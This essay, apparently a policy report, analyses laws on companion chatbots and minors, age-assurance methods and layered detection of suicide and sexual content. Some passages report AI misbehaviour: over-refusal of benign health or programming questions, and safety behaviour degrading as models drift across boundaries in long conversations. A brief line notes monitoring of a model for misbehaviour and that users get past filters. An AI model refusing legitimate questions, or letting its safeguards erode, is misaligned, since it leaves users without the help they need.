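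The law's rules on simulated companionship go well beyond California's ban on romance. A chatbot may not state or imply to a minor that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not suggest that it is a character who is human, is alive or experiences human emotions, flatter the user, or offer personal opinions. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, describes the relationship clause as covering romantic claims. The final text does not use the word "romantic", but "personal relationship" easily covers both romance and friendship. The January draft named romantic partners, friends, relatives, coaches and counsellors, and would also have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I".

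New York's law does not excuse an operator that took reasonable measures. An operator could argue that the law prohibits a "design feature" and that a rare explicit reply is only a malfunction. That argument may fail because the definition covers features that generate such outputs "at any point" in an interaction.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories were broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier draft, the Business Council argued that the bill would cover educational and research tools that minors use every day. The final law exempts a research assistance tool only if it cannot respond on other topics, so most general assistants would not qualify for that exemption.

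Colorado chose a softer duty in House Bill 1263, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2026. From 1 January 2027, it requires reasonable safeguards against sexually explicit content and measures to prevent emotional dependence, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, asked Polis to veto the bill because she thought its "technically feasible" standard would give companies too much deference. Her worry is reasonable, because the companies know far more than the state about what their models can do. But the alternative is a rule like New York's, which even a careful operator may break.

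Australia's Online Safety Act builds on the country's system for classifying films and publications. Class 1 covers material that would be refused classification, such as sexual abuse material involving children, and class 2 covers material restricted to adults, including most lawful pornography. Assessors consider the standards of reasonable adults, any literary, artistic or educational merit, and whether the material is medical, legal or scientific in character. A chatbot's reply is neither a film nor a publication, so they have to classify it as if it were a film. This test is also designed for finished works, but it protects a sex-education answer better than New York's law does because it expressly covers educational merit and medical character.

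Under the codes, the operator of a companion chatbot that can generate sexually explicit material must confirm that a user is 18 or older before giving them access to that material. The operator may check at login or when the user asks for the material, and adults keep access to legal content, according to *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a summary by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety. The summary mentions no rule against simulated romance, so the age check probably doesn't cover a chatbot telling a child it loves her without using sexual language.

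### Five requests from a 14-year-old

The differences become clearer when applied to particular conversations. In each of the following invented cases, the operator knows that the user is 14.

A girl asks a chatbot whether she can get pregnant the first time she has sex, and how to use a condom. Both Californian laws allow the chatbot to answer, because a factual reply is neither an explicit image nor obscene. Australia's criteria favour answering. In New York, instructions for using a condom arguably "facilitate" sex, and the law has no exception for health education. The narrow federal definition gives the operator a decent defence, but a company facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may prefer to refuse, which would deny the girl advice that could protect her from pregnancy and infection.

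Next, a boy asks how other people knew they were gay. His question involves no sexual act, and none of these laws' sexual-content clauses applies to it. But a vague term such as "sexual content" could lead an operator to forbid the whole topic of sexuality, and he would then get no answer. Even if he gets a good answer, in New York he would have to come out to the chatbot again each day, because the state's companionship rules bar it from using personal matters that a minor disclosed in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. This limit is defensible because a stored record of a child's orientation could hurt him if someone else read it. Adam's Law also turns off memory between conversations by default, and only a parent can turn it back on.

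The opposite problem arises when a user asks for help with a romance novel. All of these laws allow a chatbot to write a kiss between two adult characters, including Adam's Law, whose romance clause covers only interest "in the child". New York's law probably forbids a long, explicit sex scene, Australia requires an age check for one, and Adam's Law may well allow it because a scene with developed characters can have literary value for adults. California's "harmful matter" test would fit better here, since it would let an operator help with a tender scene and decline a graphic one.

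New York's broad wording is most useful for erotic role-play. It covers the chatbot's character claiming a relationship with the child, presenting itself as human and describing sexual acts. SB 243 covers almost none of the exchange. Adam's Law covers the character's declarations of desire, although an operator might argue that they were addressed to the adult character the child was playing and not to "the child". A court should reject that argument, but the legislature could have prevented it by adding "or a character the child plays".

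The hardest case is a girl who writes that her uncle has been touching her. She may have to use sexual words about a child, and a chatbot that responds only to the words will refuse to continue just when she has asked for help. Besides making an exception for information about abuse, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult. Its limit on memory also doesn't apply to information needed for a child's safety.

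New York's law has no comparable protection. When a child reports abuse, the chatbot can respond directly and tell her where to get help. The law forbids it to discourage her from seeking help from a suitable adult. But it cannot raise her feelings unprompted, and if she returns the next day, it cannot use what she told it. The attorney general can write rules under the act and could probably clarify that a chatbot may remember a child's report of abuse and ask whether she is all right.

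## Deciding which chatbots and which users are covered

The conversations with a 14-year-old described above rested on the assumptions that the law covered the chatbot and that the operator knew the user's age. Operators can rarely be sure of either. The girl may be talking to a homework tutor or a game character, which the law may not cover, and the only evidence of her age may be a birth date she invented when she signed up.

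### What makes a chatbot a companion

The California Legislature wrote a definition of "companion chatbot" for SB 243 and reused it in Adam's Law. It has four elements:

- an AI system with "a natural language interface", so that people can type or speak to it in ordinary words;
- "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs";
- the capability of "meeting a user's social needs", including through anthropomorphic (human-seeming) features;
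- the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

The elements on language and adaptive replies exclude very little. A menu bot that offers everyone the same six answers doesn't meet them, but almost anything built on a modern language model does.

Most disputes will probably be about the term "social needs", which the act doesn't define. The word "capable" makes the test depend on what the software can do, not what the operator built it to do. A lonely person might take comfort from any program that answers kindly and asks a follow-up question.

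The relationship element should exclude a chatbot that forgets its users between conversations, but the wording leaves some doubt. The phrase "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship" could make a lasting relationship only one example of how a chatbot meets social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum treats a lasting relationship as a separate requirement, which is probably right, since the definition would otherwise cover nearly every polite chatbot. The Forum still considers the definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law, which refers to keeping a user's history and starting conversations unprompted.

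A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, seems to meet all four elements. Perkins Coie stresses that the law covers only some chatbots, while Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is covered unless an exemption applies, and expects the law to cover a growing share of products. Before Governor Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned businesses that the bill might also cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. The broader reading fits the text better for general assistants.

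### Games, schools and smart speakers

An earlier version of SB 243 exempted only customer-service bots, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Lawmakers later added exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and replaced independent audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to the Legislature's September 2025 analysis.

The exemption for business tools covers a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. An airline's baggage bot qualifies. If a passenger tells it about her divorce, a lawyer could argue that it is no longer used only for customer service, but a court would more likely look at what the airline deployed it for. ChatGPT doesn't qualify, because people use it for much else.

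A game character is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Scripted characters qualify easily. If a language model writes the character's lines, the operator has to show that no player can get it to discuss depression, which is about as hard as passing AB 1064's capability test. The law applies to a character without the exemption only if the character also meets the definition. A squire who remembers the player's confidences for 100 hours might meet the player's social needs and so fit the definition, but a blacksmith who haggles over swords hardly meets those needs.

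SB 243 has no exemption for schools. A tool that only answers questions about an assigned textbook might be excluded as analysis of source information, but a tutor that greets pupils by name, remembers their past mistakes and encourages them is harder to exclude. Adam's Law, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, exempts colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings and workplaces that offer one exclusively to staff. It does not exempt primary and secondary schools, which makes sense in a law about children, so a tutoring chatbot that counts as a companion must by default stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day.

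The smart-speaker exemption is narrower than the dispute over it suggests. It covers only a stand-alone device that neither sustains a relationship nor produces output "likely to elicit emotional responses". A speaker that sets timers and plays the radio qualifies, but it would be unlikely to meet the definition of a companion even without the exemption. A speaker that remembers a family's conversations does not qualify and, on a literal reading, neither does one that tells an emotionally engaging bedtime story. Voice assistants on phones cannot use the exemption because they are not stand-alone speakers.

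### Exemptions in the 2026 state bills

In other states, companies have supported bills with wider exemptions. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. The bills closely resembled Oregon's law, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude popular chatbots from Meta and Google. The exemption is hard to justify as child protection, because a chatbot is no safer inside a social network than in its own app.

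The bills also limited which users the rules for children would cover. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", which leaves out children who use a free chatbot without registering. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, called such wording a "technical loophole".

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists were supplying whole bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The bills' similar wording suggests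 a common source but does not show who wrote it. Google did not answer questions about its role.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports some regulation of content, calling for a federal law with "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. The industry's stated objection is about privacy. Bagchi argued that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading that person's privacy, and his group feared that even Hawaii's wording would push companies into checking ages or collecting more data about behaviour. This is a serious argument for a narrow knowledge standard, but not for exempting a chatbot inside another service.

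### How age assurance works

Under SB 243, the duties towards children apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks users' ages has fewer duties. Newer laws push operators to find out whether users are minors. Operators have five main methods for doing this and often combine them.

Self-declaration is the simplest way to check age. The user types a birth date or ticks a box, and the operator stores the answer and applies the matching settings. This requires almost no personal data, but it stops almost nobody because a 13-year-old can enter a birth date five years before her own. It still has some use, since some teenagers tell the truth.

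A document check requires much more from the user. On ChatGPT, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document and sends it to Persona, a verification company. Users may cover their ID number but not their name, face or date of birth. Persona reads the date of birth and checks that a selfie matches the photo. It deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The check reads the document accurately, but a child can pass it with an older sibling's help. It also excludes adults without a suitable document. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) counts millions of Americans without current government ID.

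A selfie estimate needs no document. The camera takes a live picture, which makes it harder to pass with a photograph of someone else. A model trained on faces of known ages then estimates the person's age, and the software compares the estimate with a cut-off. The method works well on a 10-year-old or a 50-year-old but badly around 18, because many 17- and 19-year-olds look the same age. An operator can set the cut-off at 21 to catch more 17-year-olds, but more adults then have to produce a document. The company also collects an image of the user's face, even if it keeps the image only briefly.

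Behavioural prediction estimates a user's age in the background, and OpenAI began using it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how use changes over time and what age the user gave. A later help page adds the general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, or has too little information, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers. The prediction can change, so an adult may lose access to restricted content after months of normal use.

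TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was placing adults in the teenage version and that some worried about the privacy risks of correcting the error, which requires giving Persona a selfie or an ID. Users who don't want OpenAI to analyse their behaviour to predict their age can stop it only by verifying their age the same way. Age prediction is convenient because users don't have to submit anything, but the operator has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the children.

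The newest method uses a signal from the device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 243, introduces it in 2027. A parent enters a child's age when setting up a phone, laptop or tablet. The operating system or app store assigns the user to one of four age brackets, and an app must request the bracket when someone downloads and launches it. The law doesn't require photo ID, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*, and the app learns only the bracket. This method protects privacy better than any other that goes beyond asking users their age.

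The age signal still relies on self-declaration, but a parent declares the child's age once for all apps. It fails if the parent lies, the child sets up the device alone, or the family shares a tablet registered to an adult. It may also miss a child who opens the chatbot in a web browser. Under AB 1043 as passed in 2025, developers must disregard the signal if they have "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. A teacher's name and a timetable in the chat history might meet that standard, but a behavioural model's estimate of a 60% chance that the user is a child probably wouldn't.

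### Adam's Law and the choice between checking and protecting everyone

Under Adam's Law, an operator can either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for children.

An operator that checks ages starts with the AB 1043 signal. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) had predicted that such signals would be one of the main ways to decide when SB 243's child protections applied. If no signal is available, the operator must rely on an age determination made under the state's law on addictive social media feeds. A company that runs only a chatbot may never have made one. A court would probably read the clause as adopting that law's method, but the text is unclear.

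Applying the act's restrictions on romance, obscene matter, memory and time to every user avoids collecting data about age, but it also limits adults. An operator may change the memory and time settings only if it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child, so in practice an adult who wants them changed still needs an age check. The ban on romance appears to apply even to users who have proved they are adults.

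This option would suit a cooking assistant or a language tutor, whose customers would hardly notice most of the restrictions. An app that sells artificial girlfriends cannot realistically choose it. The app would have to check ages and would then have a strong reason to exclude children, because an operator that admits no children is exempt from the act's risk assessments, audits and design duties, although it must still determine ages and describe publicly how it does so. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly because he feared a ban on minors, but the law he signed instead gives some companies a reason to ban them.

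### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's attempt to offer erotica shows how much a company may depend on an age check. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, under the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". After a public backlash, he wrote that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

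In December, an OpenAI executive moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In March, the company postponed it again without setting a new date, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

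OpenAI's priorities only partly explain why it shelved the feature. Its council of mental health advisers unanimously opposed the feature when they heard in January that it was going ahead, and warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Some investors saw little profit in the idea and a large risk to the company's reputation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times report. A better age check would have addressed only some of these objections.

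ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the chatbot continued to restrict erotic requests from adults.

### What a 12% error rate means

The age check was a serious problem in itself. It took minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. If that rate applies to the whole group, the number of misclassified minors is

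0.12 × 100 million = 12 million.

This figure is rough. The Next Web put the error rate at about 10%, but described it as a share of all users, which is a different measure. The test results also date from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI has kept adjusting the model. Fewer than 12 million children might have reached the erotica, since Altman had promised it to "verified" adults and a document check would have stopped some of them. But with this many users, even a 1% error rate would let through a million children.

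OpenAI could catch more minors without improving the model at all, simply by demanding stronger evidence of adulthood. The cost falls on adults. Suppose that the model gives every user a score for how adult their behaviour looks, and that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Anyone above a cut-off gets the adult version. Suppose also that the service has 900 million adult users and that, at the cut-off that lets 12% of minors through, it wrongly restricts 5% of adults. Those assumptions fix how far the curves overlap (their centres are about 2.8 standard deviations apart), and the effect of raising the cut-off follows:

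| Minors taken for adults | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|
| 12% (12 million) | 5% (45 million) |
| 5% (5 million) | 12% (108 million) |
| 1% (1 million) | 31% (280 million) |

Only the 12% and the 100 million minors come from reporting. The real curves will have a different shape, but the general pattern does not depend on the details. Moving from 12% to 5% restricts nine more adults for each additional minor caught, and moving from 5% to 1% restricts 43 more, because the remaining minors are those who behave most like adults.

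Whether that is acceptable depends on what the restriction takes away. An adult who has to take a selfie before she can read erotica loses little, unless she has good reason not to share her photo with a verification company. An adult who wants to talk about his own self-harm may lose more if he gets responses written for a 14-year-old. Operators could therefore set a higher cut-off for erotica than for other subjects, instead of classifying each user as a child or an adult for every subject. A more accurate model would misclassify fewer adults and fewer children, but it would probably need more information about every user.

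### Keeping minors out altogether

On 29 October 2025, after the Setzer and Peralta families had sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit gradually. Teenagers could still use the service for other things, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company also introduced its own age-prediction model, along with third-party verification tools.

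The decision makes sense for a product built around relationships with invented characters, and the gradual limit gave attached users a little time to adjust. But excluding minors makes it more important to identify them accurately, because a teenager whom the system takes for an adult gets a product with no protections for her age, and she now has a reason to lie. Some of the teenagers it correctly excludes will move to other companion apps, possibly worse ones.

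The *GUARD Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require operators to bar minors from every AI companion in the country. Operators would have to freeze all existing companion accounts on the day the act took effect and restore each one only after verifying that its owner was an adult. They would also have to run the same check on new users at sign-up and repeat it periodically. Each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000.

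A typed birth date would not be enough on its own. The bill accepts age information from an operating system only if it derives from verified identification, so the ages that parents enter under AB 1043 would not meet that part of the definition. It also allows any other commercially reasonable method that can establish adulthood "with reasonable certainty". A model that misclassifies one in eight minors as adults would be unlikely to meet that standard, so most operators would have to rely on documents, bank records or perhaps selfies.

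The bill defines a companion differently from California. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. It must also show attachment to the user, engage with the user's "emotional disclosures", or present a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A ChatGPT user who writes about a break-up makes an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic answer may be enough to simulate emotional interaction. Many general assistants could therefore count as companions under the bill, and their operators would have to exclude teenagers or make the assistants respond less warmly.

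EFF welcomed the amendment that narrowed the bill to companion chatbots, but argued that a customer-service bot trained to sound sympathetic might still qualify. That fear is probably exaggerated, because the bill exempts chatbots that give limited replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. EFF's objection about families is stronger, because the bill has no exception for parental consent. A parent who wanted an isolated teenager to practise conversation with a chatbot could not allow it.

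Other proposals would keep teenagers on supervised versions of chatbots. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). OpenAI also argues that teenagers should have access to AI with built-in safeguards, and it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, according to Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in keeping these users, but teenagers do use general assistants for schoolwork, and a ban would remove that help as well as the companionship. This argument is much weaker for apps that sell only romance or emotional attachment.

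The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. The amended bill went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of them covering chatbots. These conflict with a package that the House has already passed and that several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers would have to resolve their disagreement before any of these measures could become law.

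## Detecting forbidden content in conversation

An operator that knows a user's age still has to recognise when a conversation reaches a restricted subject. A crisis protocol does not help a suicidal teenager if the software fails to detect that she is suicidal, and a ban on erotic role-play with children is hard to apply if the software does not distinguish it from questions about puberty. Operators usually combine several methods because each detects some of what the others miss.

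### The layers

A keyword list is the simplest method. The software compares each message with a list of words and phrases and triggers an action when it finds a match. This takes a tiny fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, but the software ignores the words around a match. It may flag a pupil's essay on *Romeo and Juliet* and miss a person who writes that everyone would be better off without her.

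Trained refusals are part of the chatbot's own model. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and offer supportive language instead, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The model takes in the whole conversation, up to a length limit, so it can use context that a keyword list ignores. There is no separate check to delay the reply. Most of the effort goes into training, which the developer has to repeat to change the behaviour. Trained models can still overreact to alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

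Standing instructions are quicker to change, since the operator only has to rewrite some text. The model reads them along with the conversation, which adds a little computation to each reply. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and largely fixed the problem by revising the standing instructions for its own website. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better with the website's instructions than without them. The instructions apply to only one product, so another company that builds an app on the same model has to write its own. The model also may not always follow the instructions it is given.

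An operator can run a classifier on the user's message, the chatbot's reply or both. Checking the user's message can reveal distress before the chatbot responds, but it can't show whether the reply will be harmful. Checking the reply catches dangerous text whatever the user typed, but a classifier that reads only the reply may pass an ordinary fact that is dangerous to that user. The operator also has to hold the reply back until the check finishes or risk showing part of it before blocking the rest.

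The delay can be short. The Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026) reports in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a service in which its Luna model picks from preset options in a few tenths of a second. But running even a small model on billions of messages costs far more than using a keyword list. Classifiers also misjudge severity. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when ChatGPT failed to block forbidden content, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

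Monitors that read a whole conversation are probably the layer that needs the most computing power. If a monitor rereads everything after each new message, by the 300th message it has read 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 messages, compared with 300 for a classifier that reads each message once. Software can reuse some of that work, and an operator can run the monitor less often, at the risk of reacting late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring the model whenever it uses tools. Those monitors check for misbehaviour by the model rather than distress in the user, but reading long records takes similar computing power.

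OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short records of earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger, and the user might never learn why.

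### How the layers work together

The best evidence on combining detection layers comes from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A fast classifier flags anything possibly related to suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks those flags. The chatbot also separately assesses the conversation.

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of whom worked for Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. They had another language model judge every conversation four times. Clinical psychologists then reviewed conversations that this model had flagged but the classifier system had not. They found 80 with a real risk of suicide or self-harm. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources without a flag from the classifier. The other three involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent.

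The chatbot caught nearly everything that the classifier was known to have missed, which strongly supports using more than one layer. The evidence that almost no users were missed overall is weaker, because the psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged. The count would therefore leave out any user whom all the models missed.

The classifier's own result is also weaker than the combined one. The psychologists did not check the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the 536 genuine cases that the judge flagged.

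An operator's layers protect only the people who use the operator's service. Determined users can get past filters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run it without an operator. Meta publishes Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, to accompany its downloadable models. But developers can choose whether to switch such filters on, as Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a guide for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

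### Why these subjects are hard to recognise

People who are thinking about suicide often avoid the word. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish explicit statements of intent from implicit signs, such as saying that one is a burden or feels cut off from other people. A detector that ignores implicit signs will miss some of the people in most danger, but one that flags them all will annoy many users, because many people say such things after a bad week without being suicidal.

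Some users also have private ways of referring to self-harm. One Ash user set up a code of shapes and colours for different thoughts and levels of risk. The classifier missed later messages written in that code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly using the user's earlier explanation.

Exaggeration causes the opposite error, a false alarm. A student who writes that an exam "killed" her is probably complaining about the exam. The developers of a small wellness product tested its crisis detector on 30 scenarios, including this kind of hyperbole. *Copewell* (2026) reports perfect precision, meaning every alarm was appropriate, but also says the detector tended to flag harmless exaggeration as a crisis. These findings seem to contradict each other if they come from the same tests. Thirty scenarios are also too few to measure a rare error.

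Fiction and quotation are difficult to classify because the words may not describe the user. A novelist's character can express suicidal thoughts in the same words the novelist would use about himself. If a girl pastes in a friend's message to ask how to help, a classifier may flag her as the person at risk. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* says that its classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. That is sensible when a flag only brings up a banner with crisis resources, but it would be a bad choice if the operator ended the conversation.

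Sexual content is also hard to classify, since a health question, an abused child's account and an explicit role-play may use the same words. *RELIANCE* (2026) tested moderation models on questions about reproductive health and on chatbots' answers. One model, omni-moderation, flagged as violence a question about how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel. Llama Guard mostly flagged the chatbots' answers as "specialized advice", a category so vague in this context that it might cover nearly every useful medical answer. An operator could reduce such errors by testing filters on ordinary health questions before using them on teenagers.

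Most of the available tests are in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) had to build French and German word lists to recognise refusals, because an earlier benchmark's tool worked only in English. The phrases came from what models actually wrote in those languages rather than from translating the English list. A suicide detector needs the same care, since a literal translation will miss local idioms and slang. Saltz and Leibowicz also concentrate on English and American practice, though they note that 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries.

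Even experts may disagree about what a detector should flag. In the Ash audit, the first two psychologists agreed on 97% of the cases they reviewed. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether particular replies were desirable. It may therefore be easier to agree that a conversation contains a risk than to agree on a good reply.

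A detector can at most recognise signs of danger in what a person writes, and cannot tell who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### Risk that builds over many messages

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job. A few days later he asks how to write a will, and then who could look after his dog. Many people ask these questions for ordinary reasons, and a filter that checks one message at a time won't flag them. A friend who read all the messages together might worry that he was considering suicide.

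Long conversations also make the model's own safeguards less reliable. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. This matters a great deal for companion chatbots, because a lasting relationship with one involves long conversations.

Researchers have since found similar failures elsewhere. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models in long mental health dialogues. They argue that systems now filter obviously dangerous words quite easily, and that the greater danger is a model gradually crossing boundaries as it tries to comfort the user. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply did not reliably predict safe behaviour later, and noted that multi-turn tests commonly last only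 three to ten turns.

A model's behaviour can change much sooner than that. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat a medical problem themselves. Unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. The study did not concern suicide, so its percentages may not apply to conversations about it, but the rise at the second turn suggests that follow-up questions can lead to unsafe answers even before a conversation becomes long.

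Anthropic's results show a smaller gap. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and in 86% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. The longer test also checked whether Claude asked useful questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so its stricter standard probably explains some of the difference.

Newer models seem to be better at this. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that earlier studies found chatbots amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities over a conversation, but that newer models did so less often. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported a 50% improvement in safe responses when signs of suicide or self-harm emerged gradually within one conversation, and a 39% improvement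 when they were spread across several. These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement did not give the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves 40% of responses unsafe and the second leaves 10%.

In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which usually no single message revealed the user's intent, and found that it performed significantly better than earlier models. The problem OpenAI described in 2025 is therefore smaller in current models, but operators still need to test models on conversations as long as their users' own.

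### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Three measures describe how often a detector is right:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people showing signs of danger whom the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of people not showing such signs whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who really do show signs of danger.

A detector can have high sensitivity and specificity but low precision if the danger is rare. Take a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, the total in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and apply OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate is now more than a year old and concerned ChatGPT alone, while the 1.2 billion covers OpenAI's users as a whole, so the combination is only illustrative. It gives

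0.0015 × 1.2 billion = 1.8 million people showing signs.

Suppose that the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity over a week. It finds 1.62 million of those people and misses 180,000. The other 1,198.2 million users show no such signs, but the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 12 million. Its precision is

1.62 million ÷ (1.62 million + 11.98 million) ≈ 12%.

About seven of every eight flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector is right about 99% of users. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) accounts for this effect by projecting the precision of three existing filters at different rates of crisis messages.

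The example assumes one decision per user per week. If the detector checks each message separately, its errors accumulate. With 99% specificity per message, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a specificity of about 99.99% per message. Real errors are not independent, and the same people will probably get many of them. A crime novelist or a psychiatric nurse may get a crisis notice every day, while most users never see one.

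If OpenAI had simply counted flags from a detector with 99% specificity, like the one in this example, it would have reported more than 1% of users, not 0.15%. So it must have used a more specific method or corrected for false alarms. But it might have had people or larger models examine a small sample, and examining every conversation that way may be too slow or expensive.

### Moving the threshold

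Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more people in danger but also wrongly flags more people who aren't, much as a stricter age check catches more minors but also restricts more adults. The table below uses overlapping bell curves like those in the age example, placed so that one threshold gives the 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity used above.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | People in danger missed | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
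|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.98% | 900,000 | 185,000 | 83% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 360,000 | 3.4 million | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 180,000 | 12 million | 12% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 90,000 | 30 million | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 18,000 | 120 million | 1.5% |

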